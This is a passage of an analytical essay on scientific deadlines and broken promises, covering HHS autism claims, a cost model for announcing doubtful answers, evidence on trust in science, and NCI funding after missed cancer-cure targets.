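| A warning about taking acetaminophen (Tylenol), a common painkiller, during pregnancy | Some studies had found a link with autism, but a Swedish study of more than two million children had not |
| Leucovorin, a form of folinic acid, as a promising treatment for symptoms of autism | Many autism experts thought it was too soon to tell |
| The recipients of funding from a new autism data initiative at NIH | The projects had yet to produce results |

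Only the first concerned a cause. The Transmitter's *Autism experts question HHS statements on Tylenol, leucovorin* (2025) reports that experts objected that it relied on weak evidence of correlation. Pregnant women take acetaminophen for fever and pain, so the illness, not the drug, could explain a link with autism. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had found no clear evidence that sensible use harms a baby's development, according to the Greek news report *Ο Τραμπ «ανακαλύπτει» την αιτία του αυτισμού και επιτίθεται στην παρακεταμόλη* (Reporter.gr).

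Even if acetaminophen does raise the risk of autism, it would explain little of the rise. According to the health department's own fact sheet, the share of children with a diagnosis rose from 1 in 150 in 2000 to 1 in 31 in the latest count, almost a fivefold increase. If half of all pregnant women took acetaminophen and it raised the risk by 20%, the overall rate would be only 10% higher than if nobody took it. To explain the whole increase, the drug would have to make autism nearly nine times as likely, and no pregnant woman could have used it before the rise began. Doctors attribute much of the rise to better screening and a wider definition of autism.

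In its defence, the White House pointed to studies that had found a link between acetaminophen and autism, and it can be reasonable to warn people about a possible risk before anyone has proved it. The NIH initiative also paid for new research. Roll Call's *Kennedy’s push to find cause of autism divides Hill Republicans* (2026) reports that some Republicans welcomed the attention and cited increased federal spending on autism research. Senator Jim Banks argued that both parties should thank the administration for trying to stem the rise in diagnoses, and NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said the press had drawn an unfair "caricature" of Kennedy.

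These arguments could justify a cautious warning and a research programme, but they don't show that Kennedy kept his promise. The NIH awards are especially awkward for him because the government announced who would study the causes of autism in the same month it was supposed to know what they were. He could have said that the research was just starting and that the evidence on acetaminophen was unsettled.

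The announcements led doctors and pharmacists to supply leucovorin to more children, though the briefing had offered no new evidence that it worked (Cunningham, 2026, *An unproven autism drug got a boost after a White House briefing*). Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican who had voted to confirm Kennedy, complained that the department's interest in vaccines was delaying the search for the real causes of autism. By August 2026 Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. Kennedy's research, much of it conducted in private, had still produced no evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*).

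### Working harder, checking less or announcing anyway

A deadline increases useful effort when people know how to do the work but have been putting it off or giving it too little time. This is often true of a student with an essay to write, and sometimes of an agency that has neglected a known problem. It is less often true of scientists who already work on a question full-time. They may need more staff, better instruments or a new idea, and a deadline helps only if it brings in the money for these things.

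When extra effort isn't enough, people are likely to cut back on checking, because a late project is much easier for outsiders to notice than a missing test. The best protection is to decide early which checks are essential and compromise on something else. The companies in Operation Warp Speed kept up their safety monitoring and delivered doses late instead.

The temptation to announce an answer anyway depends on what happens to a promiser who admits to having none. Let C be the credibility cost of a miss, as before. Let F be the cost of announcing an answer that turns out to be wrong, and x the chance that the answer is wrong and people find out while the promiser still has something to lose. Ignoring any credit for being right, a promiser who cares only about credibility will announce an answer if

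C > x × F

Suppose the penalty for admitting failure, C, is 50, the penalty for being exposed as wrong, F, is 200, and the answer has a 60% chance of being wrong. If a wrong answer has a one in three chance of being exposed in time, the overall chance of exposure, x, is 20%. The expected penalty for announcing the answer is then 40, which is less than the penalty for admitting failure. If outside experts can check the evidence at once and the chance of exposure doubles, the expected penalty rises to 80 and admitting failure becomes the better choice.

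If the public becomes less forgiving of missed dates and C doubles to 100, announcing the doubtful answer is worthwhile again, even with the outside experts. A harsher penalty for missing a deadline can therefore encourage the promiser to announce a doubtful answer, unless someone independent also checks it first.

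## Evidence on what missed promises do to trust and funding

In 2013 the bioethicists Zubin Master and David Resnik argued that people had mostly asserted, and seldom measured, the common claim that hype reduces public trust in science. The same is true of missed deadlines. The loss of credibility has less evidence behind it than any other quantity in the debate, though critics treat it as obvious.

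The usual reasoning, set out in Intemann's *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2020), is that exaggeration raises the public's expectations, and people lose trust and enthusiasm when science falls short. Undark's *Why Do So Many Astronomy Discoveries Fail to Live Up to the Hype?* (2021) reports that scientists share this worry and fear that the public may even question whether they deserve funding. For a missed deadline to have these effects, people have to remember the promise, notice the miss and blame the scientists, and legislators then have to care.

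### Experiments on failure and hype

Ophir and Jamieson (2021), in *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science*, tested part of this chain by randomly assigning 4,497 American adults to read one of several kinds of news story. According to *How news coverage affects public trust in science* (2021), one story was about a discovery in treating leukemia, and another covered retracted claims about eating behaviour. A third presented science as broken, citing an "alarming increase in the number of retractions", and a fourth followed psychologists trying to make their studies more reliable. A control group read about baseball.

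The stories about problems reduced trust in scientists, and the "broken" story had the widest effects. But the effects were small, and none of the stories changed support for funding science.

The funding result deserves some weight because the experiment was large. With n people in each of two groups, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, using the usual threshold for statistical significance. Five equal groups would have had about 900 people each, which gives 0.13. A shift of that size would move an average person from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. The experiment would therefore probably have picked up even a fairly small drop in support for funding, at least the kind that one story can cause. It can't rule out a larger effect from years of bad news.

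Among people who already had high trust in science, those who thought the problem stories were typical of it were more likely to believe that science corrects its own mistakes. The reverse was true among people with low trust. Supporters might likewise see a missed deadline as an honest failure at a hard problem, while sceptics might see it as proof that scientists can't deliver.

*The hype effect*, a preprint, reports an experiment in which 622 Americans each watched one of ten videos about AI in finance or self-driving cars. The videos differed in how much they exaggerated, whether they showed good or bad outcomes, and who had supposedly produced them. The amount of exaggeration had little direct effect on how credible viewers found scientists. Viewers who felt more anxious gave lower ratings to scientists, journalists and news sources.

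This is weaker evidence of no effect, because only about 62 people saw each video. By the same formula, a comparison of two videos would reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The researchers could detect smaller differences by combining videos with the same level of hype, but they could still have missed a modest loss of credibility.

Neither experiment tested a specific promise that people remembered and then saw broken. The people who watched the exaggerated videos never found out whether the claims came true. Ophir and Jamieson's participants read about retractions and unreliable studies, which may damage trust more than lateness does because they suggest bad work. But a person who has waited ten years for a treatment has more reason to be angry than someone reading about a stranger's retracted paper.

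A better experiment would describe the same institute, with the same results, to three groups. The first would hear of no promise, the second that the institute had promised a treatment as soon as possible, and the third that it had promised one by last year. The difference between the last two groups would show the effect of the date. The experiment wouldn't capture the effect of years of waiting.

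### Trust surveys across the deadline years

The General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, has measured confidence in the leaders of the scientific community since 1973. *Americans maintain high levels of trust in science* (Hamilton, 2019) reports that about 40% had "a great deal" of confidence in 2018, a share that had changed little since the survey began asking. The cancer deadlines of 1976, 2000 and 2015 and the 2007 deadline for an HIV vaccine all passed during those years.

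Confidence in medicine was less steady. According to Pew Research Center, it fell in the early 1990s, and again from 41% in 2010 to 36% in 2016. The second fall includes the year of von Eschenbach's deadline. But people asked about medicine may think of their doctor or hospital bill before they think of the NCI, and few of them had probably heard of his goal.

Stable confidence in science doesn't prove that the misses cost nothing, because the survey is too blunt to detect a small loss. Suppose one person in ten knew about a missed deadline, and a fifth of the confident people in that group lost their confidence over it. If 40% of the public was confident to begin with, the national figure would fall by

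0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than one percentage point. Pew could not distinguish even a four-point rise between 2016 and 2018 from chance. Published figures for 2018 also differ by more than that. Hamilton gives about 40%, Pew 44% and AP-NORC's *Major Declines in the Public's Confidence in Science* 48%, presumably because they processed the answers differently.

Pew has tracked trust in scientists closely only since 2016, so its figures can't show how earlier deadlines affected trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Scientists, Other Groups Declines* (2022) reports that the share of adults with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists fell from 40% in November 2020 to 29% about a year later. Confidence fell even though the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived on schedule during that period, so the trend alone can't show how meeting or missing a deadline affects trust.

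The pandemic and party politics explain the recent fall in confidence in science much better than missed promises do. In the General Social Survey, the share of respondents with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell from 48% in 2021 to 39% in 2022. AP-NORC attributes the drop mainly to Republicans, whose confidence had fallen by 23 points since 2018.

The same problem makes it hard to judge how missing the 2025 Alzheimer's deadline affected trust. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) reports that trust in NIH, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell from 74–76% in February 2024 to 60–62% in February 2026. But trust had already fallen to 67% by February 2025, well before the deadline passed. Trust in all three agencies fell together, although NIH had the largest part in the search for a treatment. In Pew Research Center's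 figures from January 2026, 77% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, about the same as a year earlier.

All Americans lived through the same deadlines, so pollsters have no comparison group that didn't experience them. They could better estimate how a missed deadline affects trust by surveying the same people before and after the date and asking whether they remember the particular promise.

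### The National Cancer Institute's budget after each miss

Appropriations are a more direct measure, because Congress decides every year how much the National Cancer Institute (NCI) gets. The table's figures, adjusted for consumer prices, come from the NCI's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President's Budget, and Enacted Appropriations*, except for 1976.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 2024 dollars |
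| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | $762 million | $4.2 billion |
| 1983 | $988 million | $3.1 billion |
| 1986 | $1,264 million | $3.6 billion |
| 1998 | $2,547 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2000 | $3,332 million | $6.1 billion |
| 2003 | $4,622 million | $7.9 billion |
| 2008 | $4,891 million | $7.1 billion |
| 2015 | $4,950 million | $6.6 billion |
| 2023 | $7,320 million | $7.5 billion |

Excluding a one-time addition for a change in the fiscal year, the National Cancer Institute's budget rose by 7% in 1977, right after the bicentennial. The comparison shows an 11% drop, from $915 million in 1976 to $815 million in 1977, because its 1976 figure covers an extra three months. The government moved the start of its fiscal year from July to October in 1976, and the institute's *Historical Budget Information* lists the $153 million for those months separately.

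Inflation reduced the value of the NCI's budget more than Congress did. In real terms, the budget fell by about a quarter between 1976 and 1983, and in 1986 it was still 14% below its 1976 level. This could be a penalty for failing to conquer cancer, so we compare the NCI with institutes that had made no such promise. The percentages below come from NIH's appropriation tables and are not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 40% in the first period and 75% in the second.

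| Institute | 1971–1976 | 1976–1983 | 1971–1983 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | +227% | +30% | +324% |
| Heart, lung and blood | +90% | +69% | +220% |
| Diabetes, digestive and kidney diseases | +30% | +130% | +200% |
| Neurological disorders | +40% | +106% | +187% |
| Allergy and infectious diseases | +24% | +120% | +173% |
| General medical sciences | +17% | +97% | +131% |

After 1976 the NCI grew more slowly than every other institute in NIH's tables, so inflation and tight federal budgets can't fully explain its slow growth. Most of the others were probably catching up. They had fallen behind inflation while Congress sharply increased cancer funding, and even in 1983 the NCI's budget had grown more since 1971 than that of any other institute listed.

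The timing also fits a programme that had finished expanding. Kalberer and Newell (1979), in *Funding impact of the National Cancer Act and beyond*, found that growth in the NCI's grants began to slow in fiscal 1976, which ended just before the bicentennial, and that construction spending was falling as fewer new cancer centres opened. Congress was hardly hostile to the NCI, giving it more than the president had requested in eight of the ten years from 1977 to 1986.

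Catching up doesn't fully explain the growth of the heart institute's budget, which had comfortably beaten inflation before 1976 and still grew more than twice as fast as the NCI's afterwards. Some members of Congress may have lost enthusiasm for cancer research, and critics had been calling the programme wasteful since 1975. If the missed date cost the NCI any money, this is the most likely period, but the budget figures can't separate the effect of the missed date from that of general disappointment with the programme.

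By contrast, the NCI's budget grew by about 60% after inflation between 1998 and 2003. The obvious cause is that Congress doubled NIH's whole budget in those years, with increases of 14 to 17% a year (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In NIH's tables, the NCI's appropriation rose by 80% before inflation over those five years, close to the heart institute's 82%. If Congress punished the NCI over the 2000 target, the effect was too small to see in these figures.

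Von Eschenbach announced the 2015 goal just as this growth was ending, and the goal doesn't seem to have brought in extra money. From 2003 to 2012, the budgets of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the heart institute each grew by about 10%, less than half the rate of inflation. The NCI's *Budget and Research Priorities* reported a flat budget between 2004 and 2008 and a 21% loss of purchasing power, measured by an index of biomedical research costs.

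After 2015, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) budget started growing again. By 2023 it was 48% higher, or about 15% after inflation. NIH's whole budget was rising by 3 to 9% a year, and the Cancer Moonshot brought the NCI additional money, but a serious loss of standing in Congress should still have made such increases harder to get. By the NCI's own measure of research costs, however, its 2024 buying power without the Moonshot money was 15% below that of 2003, according to an NCI presentation.

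### Who bears the cost

The people who announce a deadline often face the fewest consequences for missing it, because many have left by the time it arrives. Clinton's presidency ended six years before his HIV vaccine deadline, and both leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned three years before the team's deadline. In Vivo's *The promise or the poison of false hope* describes a "promises market" in which scientists and politicians both gain from optimistic claims, and observes that broken promises in science are rarely judged.

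This changes which promises look worth making. Suppose a promiser gets the full benefit of a deadline but bears only a share k of the expected credibility cost. In the notation of the first section, the promise is worthwhile for that person if

M − D > k × (1 − p) × C

The five-year promise in the first section had a total cost of 120 and a benefit of only 70, but it still leaves the promiser better off if they bear less than 58% of the cost (70 divided by 120).

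The institution and its later leaders bear more of the consequences of a missed deadline than the people who set it do. Sociologists including Harro van Lente and Mads Borup have studied how promises in science turn into obligations. The Alzheimer's deadline became an obligation for the scientists who drew up milestones to fit it and the NIH staff who estimated the cost every year, though most of them had not chosen the date.

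A missed promise can also hurt researchers in the same field who never endorsed it. The Michael J. Fox Foundation's *Promises, Promises* gives the example of gene therapy, which treats disease by changing or adding genes. In 1995 an expert panel set up by Harold Varmus, then director of NIH, concluded that scientists and others had "oversold" the early treatments. Many people wrongly believed that gene therapy was already highly successful, and the panel warned that this threatened confidence in the field.

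Slower growth in funding also affects researchers, whatever the reason for it. Kalberer and Newell found that the number of traditional research grants the NCI awarded fell in 1977 for the first time in seven years, while applications were increasing faster than ever. Most of the scientists who missed out that year had not promised to conquer cancer by 1976.

Patients have the most to lose if they plan around the date. Intemann points out that science communication has several aims that can conflict, including creating enthusiasm and giving people information they can use to predict what will happen. A legislator may understand "by 2025" as a call for money, while a patient may take it as a forecast. Someone diagnosed in 2020 with early Alzheimer's disease might have put off moving closer to their children because they expected an effective treatment within five years. By 2025 they might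 have been too ill to make that decision themselves.

This can happen without anyone making a false statement. Intemann gives the example of a news report on a stem cell trial in stroke patients. The article made clear that the trial had only 18 patients and was designed to test safety, but the headline was about helping a stroke patient walk. Readers could easily have concluded that the treatment worked. A deadline surrounded by careful qualifications can mislead patients in the same way if they remember only the date.

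No one knows how often patients make decisions based on a research deadline. The harm would barely show up in trust surveys or appropriations, since the people affected are a small part of the public and have little influence over budgets. To measure it, researchers would have to ask patients and their families when they expect a treatment, where they got that date, and what they have postponed because of it.
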